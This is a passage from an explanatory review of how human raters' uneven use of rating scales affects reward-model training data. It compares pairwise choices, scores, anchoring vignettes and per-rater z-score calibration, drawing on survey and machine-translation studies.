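An offset is harmless if it shifts all the answers to a prompt equally. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the next stage of training as maximising

$$\text{expected reward} - \tau \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

where τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Adding 2 points to the reward of every answer to a prompt adds 2 to the expected reward whatever the model writes, so the best thing to write stays the same. Stretch does have an effect. Doubling all the rewards for a prompt is equivalent to halving τ for that prompt. If raters with a large stretch score the coding prompts, training will change the model's coding more than its writing.

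In HelpSteer2, each annotator scored both answers to a prompt, which keeps most differences in severity between prompts rather than between answers.

### Why the order of two answers is safer

Suppose that one rater, with offset a and stretch b, scores answers A and B. Ignoring random error, the difference between the scores is

$$(a + b\,q_A) - (a + b\,q_B) = b\,(q_A - q_B)$$

The offset cancels, and a positive stretch can't change which answer scores higher. Ada gave the poor answer a 4 and the average answer a 5, while Ben gave them a 1 and a 3, so both ranked the average answer higher. The order stays the same even if a rater's scores don't follow a straight line, as long as the rater never gives a better answer a lower score.

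However, the order can disappear if two answers get the same score. The imaginary rater from the first section who favours the endpoints gives a 5 to any answer with a perceived quality above 0.6. Answers with qualities of 0.8 and 1.8 therefore both get a 5, and this rater's scores produce no usable pair. The evenly spaced rater gives the same answers a 4 and a 5.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* shows that tied scores can miss preferences. Its annotators scored two answers and then chose between them. When the two answers had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. In the researchers' early experiments, pairs derived from scores also made comparatively poor training data for Bradley-Terry reward models.

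If random error enters after the rater has stretched the scale, a larger stretch also makes the rater more likely to put two answers in the right order, because the real difference is larger relative to the error. For two answers one unit apart, with a random error of one point in each score, a rater with a stretch of 2 gets the order right 92% of the time, compared with 64% for a rater with a stretch of 0.5. These mistakes make the reward model underestimate the gap in quality, though they don't systematically favour either answer.

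A direct choice avoids scores altogether. The rater simply picks the answer that seems better, so there is no offset or stretch to cancel.

### Where scale use comes back

Differences in how raters use the scale cancel out only if the same rater judges both answers and training uses just their ranking. Developers can break these conditions without noticing.

Uneven scale use can reach a reward model through pairs built from different raters' scores, as when the poor answer Ada rated beat the average one Ben rated. If raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, as in the earlier example, and everyone has a stretch of 1, an answer one point better than another will lose about 16% of such pairs even without random error.

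Averaging scores before pairing answers can have the same effect if the two answers have different sets of raters. Suppose only Ada scores the poor answer, while Ada and two raters like Ben score the average one. The poor answer gets a 4, and the average answer gets a mean of (5 + 3 + 3)/3, or 3.67. The poor answer wins, although Ada, the only person who scored both, scored it lower.

Cut-offs for ties favour raters who spread their scores widely. If one rater scores two responses 90 and 70, and another expresses the same difference in quality as 60 and 55, a developer who treats gaps of less than 10 points as ties would keep the first rater's pair and lose the second's. Letting raters declare ties themselves doesn't fully solve this because, according to *SoliReward* (2025), it is hard to define a standard threshold for a tie.

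Adding up scores for several criteria can produce the wrong ranking when a rater's stretch differs between criteria. Suppose A is 1.5 units more accurate than B, B is 1 unit better in style, and the developer wants to weight the two equally. A rater with a stretch of 1 for accuracy and 2 for style will put A ahead by 1.5 points on accuracy and B ahead by 2 points on style. B gets the higher total, although A is better overall and would win if the rater had the same stretch for both criteria.

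Finally, some training methods use the size of the gap. A weighted version of the Bradley-Terry loss multiplies each pair's contribution by the gap m:

$$\text{loss} = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$$

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in quality into a probability. If each comparison is weighted by the gap between its raw scores, a rater who gives 90 and 70 counts four times as much as one who gives 60 and 55. Suppose the first rater prefers answer A and the second prefers answer B. An unweighted model would learn that each answer has a 50% chance of winning, while the weighted model would give A a chance of 20/(20 + 5), or 80%. If the first rater simply spreads scores more widely, A's higher probability comes from scale use.

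Weighting can still be useful. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared three losses, counting "slightly better" as a gap of 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can identify the better of two answers.

| Use of the gap | Trained from scratch | Trained on helpfulness scores first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.5% | 92.7% |
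| As a margin the preferred answer must exceed | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| As a weight | 92.7% | 93.7% |

A model that only predicted helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, so training on scores worked about as well as training on choices in this test. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the weighted loss. These results suggest that preference strength is informative, but they don't show that it means the same thing to every rater. The researchers also averaged several annotators' choices for most pairs, which should reduce the effect of any one person's style.

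### What a choice leaves out

Choosing between two answers doesn't show how good either one is, so a winner picked from two excellent answers looks the same in the data as one picked from two useless ones. *HelpSteer2-Preference* let annotators declare both answers invalid but excluded those judgments from training. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot is good enough to release therefore needs scores or some other absolute standard.

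Choices without grades also don't record how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe one model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another that makes small improvements on two prompts. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the medical fix matters far more. They prove that no training method using only such choices can always find the model its developer would prefer.

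The Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people make the same choice. But nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, just as they would prefer one without a dangerous medical mistake, so the model would estimate similar gaps for the two. Most datasets also contain only one choice per pair, so a developer can't observe these frequencies directly.

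Comparisons that also ask how strongly a rater prefers an answer bring back uneven scale use. Whitfill and Slocum had five people say how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing between the answers. Some people name larger sums than others, so the researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes differences in how widely people spread their amounts, but it also removes a real difference if one person cares more about the quality of answers than another.

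Models trained on the payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than models trained on choices. That test favours the payment data because it measures how well models predict payments. Models trained on payments also did better on outside tests such as Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, which is stronger evidence that the amounts contained useful information.

Graded choices have the same weakness as scores, because one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and removed pairs with a wide spread or an average near zero. Much of that increase was inevitable, because this filtering removed disagreements.

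Even an ungraded choice can depend on where the answers appear. Annotators in the same study preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. The difference may not be position bias, because stronger models may have written more of the second answers, and the helpfulness scores favoured the second answers by a similar amount. Randomising the order would cancel a preference for one position on average, but it would not cancel a shared preference for long answers. Whitfill and Slocum cite several studies in which preference-based measures rewarded longer replies.

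### How much more reliable are comparisons?

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) reports an early direct test. In best-worst scaling, people see several items, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. With four items, these two picks show the order of every pair except the middle two, which is five of the six pairs.

Online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. For the rating method, 20 workers scored each term on a nine-point scale. For best-worst scaling, ten workers judged each of about 6,400 sets of four terms, which gave the same total number of annotations as the rating method. A term's best-worst score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

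Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeatedly split each method's annotations into random halves and compared the rankings from the two halves. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% as many annotations. The largest difference was for positive phrases that contained a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

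The experiment counted annotations rather than working time, and comparing four terms may take more effort than rating one. Comparing four long chatbot answers would be much harder than comparing four short phrases, so the saving may not apply there.

A more recent experiment did record the time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The experts scored the paintings from 1 to 5, and two days later they began comparing pairs of the same paintings.

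The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795) than from scores (0.697), where 1 means identical rankings. But the comparisons took about 108 hours, while the scores took about 7. Many more experts could have given scores in that time. The experts also already knew the paintings when they compared them, which may have increased their agreement.

The experts could look at reference paintings for the score levels at any time, yet the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% for some experts to 81% for others. Part of this range may reflect the paintings, because each panel scored a different type. The comparisons reduced the problem but didn't remove it, since the share of ties still ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Zhao and colleagues then combined the two methods, using the comparisons to order the paintings and the scores with the least disagreement to place that order on the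 1-to-5 scale.

The evidence from translation is weaker. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the same three raters judged each translation in all three formats. The experiment used 377 Chinese-English and 104 English-German segments, but the main analysis left out Chinese-English segments judged by one unusually severe translator.

| Format | Agreement, Chinese-English | Agreement, English-German | Ties, Chinese-English | Ties, English-German |
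| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% | 7% |
| Marking errors with two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% | 12% |
| Choosing the better of two translations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% | 16% |

Choosing between translations barely improved agreement, but it was about a third cheaper than marking errors in one translation at a time. In the one-at-a-time format, translators mainly marked errors rather than choosing an overall score, so there may have been less uneven scale use for comparisons to remove.

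Seeing two translations together helped more when translators marked errors. If both Chinese-English translations contained an error in the same place, translators marked it consistently 68% of the time, up from 27% when they saw the translations separately. For English-German, consistency rose from 45% to 79%. Song and colleagues collected the separate judgments in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, so practice or changes in the translators' habits could explain part of the difference.

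### When scores and choices disagree

Scoring answers and choosing between them can give different results, even for the same answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model, from 1 to 7. Separately, they had people choose between pairs of the same answers or call them equal. The two methods gave the same result for only 41% of 500 pairs.

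Most disagreements involved a tie. In 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The two methods gave opposite winners in 14% of pairs, which is about a third of the pairs in which both gave a winner.

Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with those of three others, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to scores and choices gives 63.1%, so changing the format seems to have caused about as much disagreement as changing the person. Close calls are also hard to judge consistently. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified human evaluators struggled to be consistent when choosing between complex, high-quality answers.

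The evaluation format can still affect which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When human judges made direct choices, the reward model trained on choices improved the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When the judges gave scores instead, the model trained on choices improved the win rate by 4.3 points and the one trained on scores by 5.0. A developer who trains on choices and tests only with choices may overestimate the advantage of training on choices. Length doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because preferred and rejected answers had about the same average length.

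### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Cancelling differences in scale use helps only if raters have an opinion to express. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings of AI answers don't reflect a stable preference. They looked for people who contradicted themselves in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. Both datasets use scores from 0 to 100.

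The first criterion was a difference of at least 15 points between one person's scores for very similar items, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of scores (20%) met this criterion, as did 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem, because in four of the seven prompt pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a large difference could be correct.

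Ghafouri and colleagues also applied a stricter criterion, a difference of more than 30 points, to scores for the three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings. The scores differed by that much in 16.7% of 281 cases. One person gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

In 44 of the contradictory PRISM cases, the person had scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt from the same model. The researchers sorted these by likely cause:

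| Likely cause | Cases | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No real opinion | 25 | 57% | A reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | 32% | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | 9% | A reply that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | 2% | A reply that agreed with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

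These are shares of the contradictions, not of all ratings. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment. For example, they assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, but a rater might find the same greeting friendly one day and empty the next.

Calibration cannot correct the scores of a person who has no opinion. It applies one rule to all of a person's scores, and no rule that preserves their order can turn 10, 50 and 100 into the same number. In the linear model, this person has a stretch of zero, so their scores contain only an offset and random error. Z-score standardization would give that error the same spread as other people's real opinions. Asking the person to choose directly doesn't help either, because they still have to pick an answer.

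Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different causes of noisy ratings need different treatment, even if a more elaborate statistical model could estimate how noisy each rater is. An opinion formed on the spot may contain some information about what people value, but a rating with no opinion behind it contains none. Giving unreliable raters less weight could still limit the damage, but it couldn't recover a preference the rater never had.

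They also found that the less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores could be a side effect of the scale, because people who score almost everything near 100 have little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

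### When a rater changes over time

Some contradictions may arise because a person's use of the scale drifts. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had workers rate 180 terms twice, at intervals from a few minutes to a few days. The two ratings differed 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points when they did. Differences were more common after longer intervals, which could reflect drift, but workers may also have remembered their first rating when the interval was short.

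A change in a rater's severity cancels out if the rater scores two answers together, but not if hours pass between them. A rater who becomes one point harsher by the afternoon will give an answer a lower score than an equally good one received that morning. Asking the rater to choose between the two answers avoids this, because the rater judges both at the same time.

Comparisons offer no protection if the rater's preferences change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress or distressing material could lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose raters would normally pick the comforting answer 50% of the time, and this effect raises that chance by 15 percentage points in 20% of choices. The overall chance becomes 53%. The Bradley-Terry model would then score comforting answers 0.12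 units higher, and collecting more choices under the same conditions wouldn't remove the difference.

These numbers are only illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to audit for the problem but provide no data from raters. Developers who record who made each choice and when could look for changes within a session, while accounting for changes in the prompts. The most direct test would check whether preferences shift as raters see more distressing material, but it would require companies' private records. The planned pilot study would instead measure how three versions of an open model respond to 200 prompts, so even a clear result couldn't show that the raters' state had caused it.

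## Can anchoring vignettes put raters on one scale?

Comparisons can't show whether an answer is good enough, so developers sometimes need scores even though people use the scale differently. Developers can measure these differences by having every rater score the same few examples, which survey researchers call anchoring vignettes. If two people see the same quality in an example but give it different scores, the difference must come from how they use the scale or from random error.

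### The clean-water vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked people how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues they cared about, with five possible answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". People then answered the same question about five imaginary characters who all lack clean drinking water. Alison has the most influence, because she and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to help and looks likely to win. Imelda is collecting signatures for a petition. Jane sees no point in voting for the opposition, which is sure to lose. Toshiro's local leaders have put industrial development ahead of clean water. Moses can't vote, believes nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

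In 2002, 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico answered these questions. In their raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexican respondents did. That was hard to believe, because Mexican voters had recently removed the governing party in an election widely regarded as free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in the vignettes.

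After adjusting for age, sex and education, King and colleagues estimated that Chinese respondents' perceived influence was 0.67 units higher than Mexican respondents' without the vignettes and 0.36 units lower with them. One unit is the standard deviation of perceived influence among people who share the same country, age, sex and education. The estimate reversed because Chinese respondents moved from "no say" to "little say" at a level of influence about 1.06 units lower than Mexican respondents did. That difference would make people with 0.36 units less influence appear to have about 0.70 units more, which is close to the 0.67 estimated without the vignettes.

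Unlike political influence, eyesight can be measured directly, using an eye chart. In surveys of 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia, the chart showed clearly worse vision in China, but people's ratings of their own vision differed by only 0.01 units between the countries. After King and colleagues used vignettes to correct the ratings, the Chinese respondents' estimated vision was 0.46 units worse than the Slovak respondents'. The correction got the direction right, but the eye chart uses a different scale, so it can't confirm the size of the gap.

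### From scores to positions

The simplest correction replaces the score of the target (the person or answer the researcher wants to measure) with its position among the vignette scores. Three vignettes give seven possible positions: below the lowest vignette (1), equal to it (2), between the lowest and the middle (3), equal to the middle (4), between the middle and the highest (5), equal to the highest (6) or above it (7). In general, J vignettes give 2J + 1 positions.

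Suppose that three raters all give a target a 4:

| Rater | Lowest vignette | Middle vignette | Highest vignette | Target | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Bruno | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Carla | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Although Bruno and Carla gave the target the same score, Bruno thinks it is better than every vignette and Carla thinks it is only as good as the middle one.

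The recode requires no assumption about how far apart a rater's thresholds are, but it is coarse. Position 7 covers everything from slightly better than the highest vignette to perfect. The 40% of Chinese respondents who placed themselves below Moses all fall in the lowest position, however much they differ.

King and colleagues also give a finer version for raters whose scores follow a straight line. If the lower of two vignettes counts as 0 and the higher as 1, the target's quality is

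$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{target's score} - \text{lower vignette's score}}{\text{higher vignette's score} - \text{lower vignette's score}}$$

The subtractions remove the offset, and the division removes the stretch. For example, the poor and good answers that Ada and Ben scored from 1 to 7 can serve as vignettes for the average one. Ada gave the average answer a 5, so its quality is (5 − 4)/(6 − 4), or 0.5. Ben gave it a 3, and (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) is also 0.5.

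Random error in real ratings makes this formula unreliable. If a rater happens to give both vignettes nearly the same score, the denominator is tiny, which magnifies every error in the target's score.

### Ties and misordered vignettes

A tie makes the position uncertain only when the target gets the same score as the tied vignettes. If a rater scores the vignettes 2, 3 and 3 and the target 3, the target equals both the middle and the highest vignette, so its position could be 4, 5 or 6. A target score of 4 would still give a single position, 7.

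Misordered vignette scores can leave a wider range of possible positions for the target. Suppose a rater scores the lowest, middle and highest vignettes 2, 4 and 3, and the target 3. The target's score is between those of the lowest and middle vignettes, which suggests position 3, but it also equals the highest vignette's score, which suggests position 6. The target could be anywhere from position 3 to position 6.

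In *anchors*, a guide to software for the method, Wand, King and Lau describe four ways to handle these ranges. Analysts can drop the affected people, divide each person equally among the possible positions, estimate the most likely positions from the person's characteristics, or consider a worst case that puts as many people as possible in the same position. The third approach comes from King and Wand's *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (2007). In a comparison of political freedom in East Asia and Oceania, the four methods produced quite different charts.

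The choice matters because ties and misorderings are common. In the political-freedom data, 3,500 people rated six vignettes about freedom to criticise the government. Only 773 used more than one score and never contradicted the intended order, while 233 gave all six vignettes the same score. The intended order was part of the problem. In one vignette, Kay publishes criticism in newspapers. In another, Michael speaks his mind although he knows that criticism is frowned upon. The researchers considered Kay freer, but more respondents rated Michael as freer. After Wand and colleagues reversed the order of this pair and another troublesome pair, 1,246 people met the same standard.

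Researchers can also ask people about contradictory scores during the survey. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025), 300 people in the UK rated five imaginary lives from 0 to 10. Anyone who rated a clearly better life below a worse one could revise the scores or explain them.

### Modelling the thresholds

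The recode requires every person to rate every vignette. King and colleagues' statistical version avoids this by predicting people's thresholds from traits such as country, age and education:

$$\tau_1 = \gamma_1 V, \qquad \tau_k = \tau_{k-1} + e^{\gamma_k V}$$

V is the list of a person's traits, and the weights γ describe how each trait moves the thresholds. The exponential is always positive, so each threshold is above the one before it. The model assigns each vignette the same level for everyone and uses the same thresholds for a person's vignette ratings and self-rating. Without vignettes, the analyst couldn't tell whether people in one country had more influence or merely lower thresholds.

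A researcher can then show the vignettes to only some respondents. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), an FAQ about the method, suggests that four vignettes may be enough, each shown to a quarter of the sample. This would add only one question per person.

However, the model gives identical thresholds to any two people with the same traits. That may be acceptable for comparing countries, where individual differences partly average out, but it works poorly for correcting individual raters because traits such as age and education predict response style only weakly. A developer who wants to correct each rater therefore needs that rater's own scores for the anchors.

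### Two assumptions

Both versions require response consistency, meaning that people apply the same thresholds to the vignettes and the target. This fails if, for example, people are modest about themselves but not about others. Such modesty could partly explain why so many Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses.

Anchoring vignettes also require vignette equivalence, which means that everyone sees the same level in a given vignette, apart from random error. While preparing their health surveys, King and colleagues considered describing someone who could run 20 km. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, and therefore less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

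Consistency doesn't have to be perfect for the correction to help. Suppose a person rates themselves 1 point too low and the vignettes 0.6 points too low. The correction reduces the error in the self-rating from 1 point to 0.4. It increases the error only if the error on the vignettes is in the opposite direction or is more than twice as large as the error on the self-rating. According to *Anchoring Vignettes*, the two errors will normally be similar because the same person makes both. This argument doesn't apply to failures of equivalence, because someone who misunderstands a vignette may have no unusual habit when rating themselves.

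### Tests on health surveys

Early tests of equivalence mostly checked whether people put the vignettes in the expected order. This test is weak because two groups can agree on the order but see very different distances between the vignettes. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) also compared the distances, using World Health Organization surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries and a US survey of 4,528 people.

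Many of the health vignettes failed even the weak test. In the ten countries, the share of people who ordered all five vignettes as expected ranged from 44% for sleep to 70% for mobility, even though ties counted as correct. In the US survey, the share ranged from 71% to 91%, but there were only three vignettes per topic, which are easier to order.

For the stronger test, Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues fixed the position of one vignette and estimated how far each group placed the others from it. If everyone understood the vignettes alike, these distances would be the same in every group. The test rejected equivalence for all eight topics in the ten countries and all five in the US. Many of the differences were not trivial, although samples this large can also reveal trivial ones. Among men under 50 who had completed only primary school, the estimated distance between the mildest and the worst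 pain vignette was 1.3 standard deviations in Mexico and 4.5 in Russia.

Respondents in different countries probably understood some of the wording differently. One pain vignette referred to excessive computer use, which may mean little where few people work at computers, and several vision vignettes mentioned reading, although literacy varies between countries. Mexican respondents may also have misunderstood the answer "Extreme/Cannot do", since only 14% of them chose it for the worst pain vignette, compared with 49% of respondents elsewhere.

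The distance test assumes that random error is equally large in every group, so people who answer more erratically will appear to place the vignettes closer together. Mexican respondents were also especially likely to misorder the vignettes, so their short distances may partly reflect confusion rather than a different idea of pain. Confusion would make the correction less precise but wouldn't necessarily bias it as much as a different understanding of the vignettes would.

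Response consistency did better. For vision and mobility, Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues estimated people's thresholds once from the vignettes and once from self-ratings combined with eye tests, timed walks and similar measures. The two sets of thresholds were spaced very similarly overall, though not for vision in Russia. However, Bago d'Uva and colleagues, who developed the distance test, found that both assumptions failed in an English survey of older people, and Au and Lorgelly's interviews suggested that people often judged themselves and the vignettes by different standards.

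These results also affect how much we can rely on the China and Mexico comparison. King and colleagues estimated that the five clean-water vignettes fell in the expected order in their combined sample, but didn't test whether people in the two countries saw the same distances between the vignettes. The direction of the corrected difference fits what was known about the two governments, but its estimated size, 0.36 units, is much less certain.

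### Tests on school surveys

The 2012 round of PISA, an international test and survey of 15-year-olds, included vignettes about teachers. In its trial run, more motivated students within a country tended to do better at mathematics, but countries with higher average motivation tended to do worse. Correcting the answers with the vignettes made the relationship across countries positive too.

He, Buchholz and Klieme (2017), in *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports*, analyzed main survey data from 296,415 students in 64 cultures. They corrected students' ratings of how supportive their teachers were and how well the teachers managed the classroom. Both scales then tended to be more comparable across cultures and more positively related to mathematics scores. Country rankings changed substantially, with Asian cultures moving to the top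 for teacher support.

A stronger relationship between corrected scores and achievement doesn't prove that the correction worked. He and colleagues found that students with lower achievement and fewer social and economic advantages misordered vignettes more often. Corrected scores depend partly on how well students understand the vignettes, so the correction may have added some information about academic skill to ratings of teachers.

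The vignettes' ranking of teachers was also debatable. The most supportive teacher set homework every other day and the next most supportive set it once a week, but a student could reasonably see less homework as a sign of more concern. *A Note on Construct Validity of the Anchoring Method in PISA 2012* examined 12 corrected scales and found that they grouped into different underlying dimensions from the uncorrected ones, so it is unclear whether they still measured the same traits.

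*Comparisons of student perceptions of teachers performance in the classroom* (2018) applied the statistical version to the same survey and found that countries differed significantly in their standards for classroom management. Adjusting for these standards substantially improved the correlations between country averages and outside measures.

### Fixed answers for AI raters

To use the method for AI ratings, a developer can choose a set of anchor answers that cover the relevant range of quality and mix them, unmarked, with the answers that raters are scoring. Every rater scores the same anchors. The developer can then see where a rater's score for each new answer falls among that rater's anchor scores, or use the anchor scores to adjust the rater's other scores.

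Response consistency should be easier to achieve in ratings of AI systems than in surveys about health or political influence, because raters score the anchors and the new answers on the same question and have no personal stake in either. If they don't know which answers are anchors, they can't deliberately apply a different standard to them.

Labelled examples, by contrast, are meant to teach people how to use the scale. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* describes survey experiments in which showing vignettes before the self-rating could help communicate what the question meant. But examples don't guarantee a common scale. The experts who scored Chinese paintings could consult reference paintings, yet they differed widely in how often they used the endpoints. A developer could train raters with labelled examples, then use unlabelled ones to measure the remaining differences between raters.

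One anchor per rater is not enough. In the first section's example, the offsets of three raters left an uncertainty of 0.40 points in a system's average. Estimating each rater's offset from a single anchor and subtracting it would leave the uncertainty at 0.40, because this removes the offset but adds the random error in the anchor's score, which is as large as a typical offset in that example. Ten anchors per rater would reduce the uncertainty to 0.13, but so would using thirty raters and no anchors, so anchors are most useful when qualified raters are scarce.

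### A calibration set for 14 languages

Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, used this approach to compare machine translation quality in 14 languages. Different people evaluated the Hindi and Bulgarian translations, so a difference in scores could come from the translations or from the evaluators. All the evaluators could read English, so each also scored the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences. Each pair consisted of a machine translation into English and a human translation of the same text, and evaluators rated from 1 to 5 how closely the meanings matched. The researchers chose pairs that covered the whole range of quality and on which several earlier evaluators had agreed.

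The researchers corrected scores by shifting them by a constant. If an evaluator averaged 3.2 on the calibration set and the agreed average was 3.0, they subtracted 0.2 from that evaluator's other scores. To compare languages, they calculated one shift per language rather than one per evaluator.

Some scores shifted a lot. For translation into English, Hindi's score fell from 4.94 to 4.64 and Bulgarian's rose from 3.70 to 4.19, which reduced the gap between them from 1.24 points to 0.45. Across both translation directions, the correlation between the human scores and an automatic measure of translation quality rose from 0.80 to 0.85. Licht and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true scores to check against and that the automatic measure is unreliable. With only 14 languages, some of the improvement may be due to chance.

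A shift corrects severity but not stretch, so Ada and Ben would still disagree about the poor and the good answer. Licht and colleagues also tried to correct stretch by using the scores for human translations as a second fixed point. This produced a correlation of 0.84, no better than the shift alone. But they assumed that the human translations were equally good in every language, so the result is weak evidence about whether correcting stretch is useful in general.

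Evaluators compared two English sentences in the calibration set but sentences in two different languages in the real task, so they could easily tell the tasks apart. Licht and colleagues assumed that evaluators would apply the same standards to both.

### Choosing and replacing anchors

Equivalence is still hard to achieve when raters differ in expertise. Suppose one of five anchor answers is fluent but contains a serious medical mistake. Doctors score the five answers 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1. Another rater uses the scale exactly as they do but misses the mistake, and gives 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. This rater's average is 4.2 instead of 3.4, so a shift would treat the lack of medical knowledge as leniency and deduct 0.8 points from all of the rater's scores, including those for recipes and emails.

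Anchors that every rater can judge, or separate anchors for each subject, avoid this problem. Choosing only answers on which earlier raters agreed, as Licht and colleagues did, also helps. But uncontroversial anchors may not show how raters use the scale on difficult answers, where their scores could differ most.

A translated anchor may be clearer or clumsier than the original, so raters working in different languages may not be scoring the same answer. Licht and colleagues avoided translation by using English for everyone, but a rater with weaker English could still miss an error that others noticed.

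Raters may also remember an anchor and repeat their old score, which would hide any change in their severity. A larger pool lets the developer show different anchors each time, but someone must first establish how the anchors compare in quality. Not everyone has to score the whole pool, because raters who share only some answers can still be linked through other raters.

Finally, anchors need to be close in quality to the answers that raters are scoring. *Anchoring Vignettes* gives the example of a person who can run 500 miles in a day, which would be useless for measuring ordinary people's mobility. AI developers are more likely to have anchors that are too low in quality. If a team keeps anchors from an old chatbot, nearly every answer from a new one may rank above all of them, and the recode would then put adequate and excellent answers alike in the top position.

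## What does calibrating each rater's scores recover, and what does it need?

Anchor answers cost extra ratings, so many researchers estimate each rater's habits from the scores they already have. The simplest method is z-score standardization, which replaces a score x with

$$z = \frac{x - \text{the rater's mean}}{\text{the rater's standard deviation}}$$

Ada's three scores (4, 5 and 6) have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, while Ben's (1, 3 and 5) have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1.

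Translation researchers have long used this method. WMT made a 0-to-100 slider its main format in 2017 and standardized each rater's scores. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) also standardized slider scores to compare machine and human translations. *A Comparison of Approaches to Document-level Machine Translation* (2021) combined z-scores with shuffling, so that each rater judged every system about equally often. Song and colleagues standardized scores even though their raters were professional translators. Outside translation, *ELQA* standardized 1-to-5 ratings separately for each criterion, since a rater may be strict about one and lenient about another.

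### When a rater's average reflects the work

Suppose one rater scores only a strong system and gives it an average of 90, while another scores only a weak system and gives it an average of 40. Standardizing each rater's scores sets both averages to 0, so the systems tie. This treats the whole 50-point gap as a difference between the raters, although all of it could have come from the systems.

Smaller differences in workload also matter. In an example from Knowles, a rater scores four translations 25, 50, 50 and 75, so a score of 50 becomes a z-score of 0. If one of the translations scored 50 were replaced with one scored 0, the other 50 would have a z-score of 0.39, even though that translation and its raw score hadn't changed. If the replacement were scored 100, the z-score would be −0.39.

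One solution is to calculate every rater's mean and standard deviation from the same items. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied this option with data from WMT's 2022 competition, where the raters for six language pairs each scored a shared set of about 100 segments. The shared set adds proportionally less work when raters score more segments overall. It added an eighth to the work of the typical English-Japanese rater, who scored 800 other segments, but less than 3% for the typical English-Chinese rater, who scored 3,600 others.

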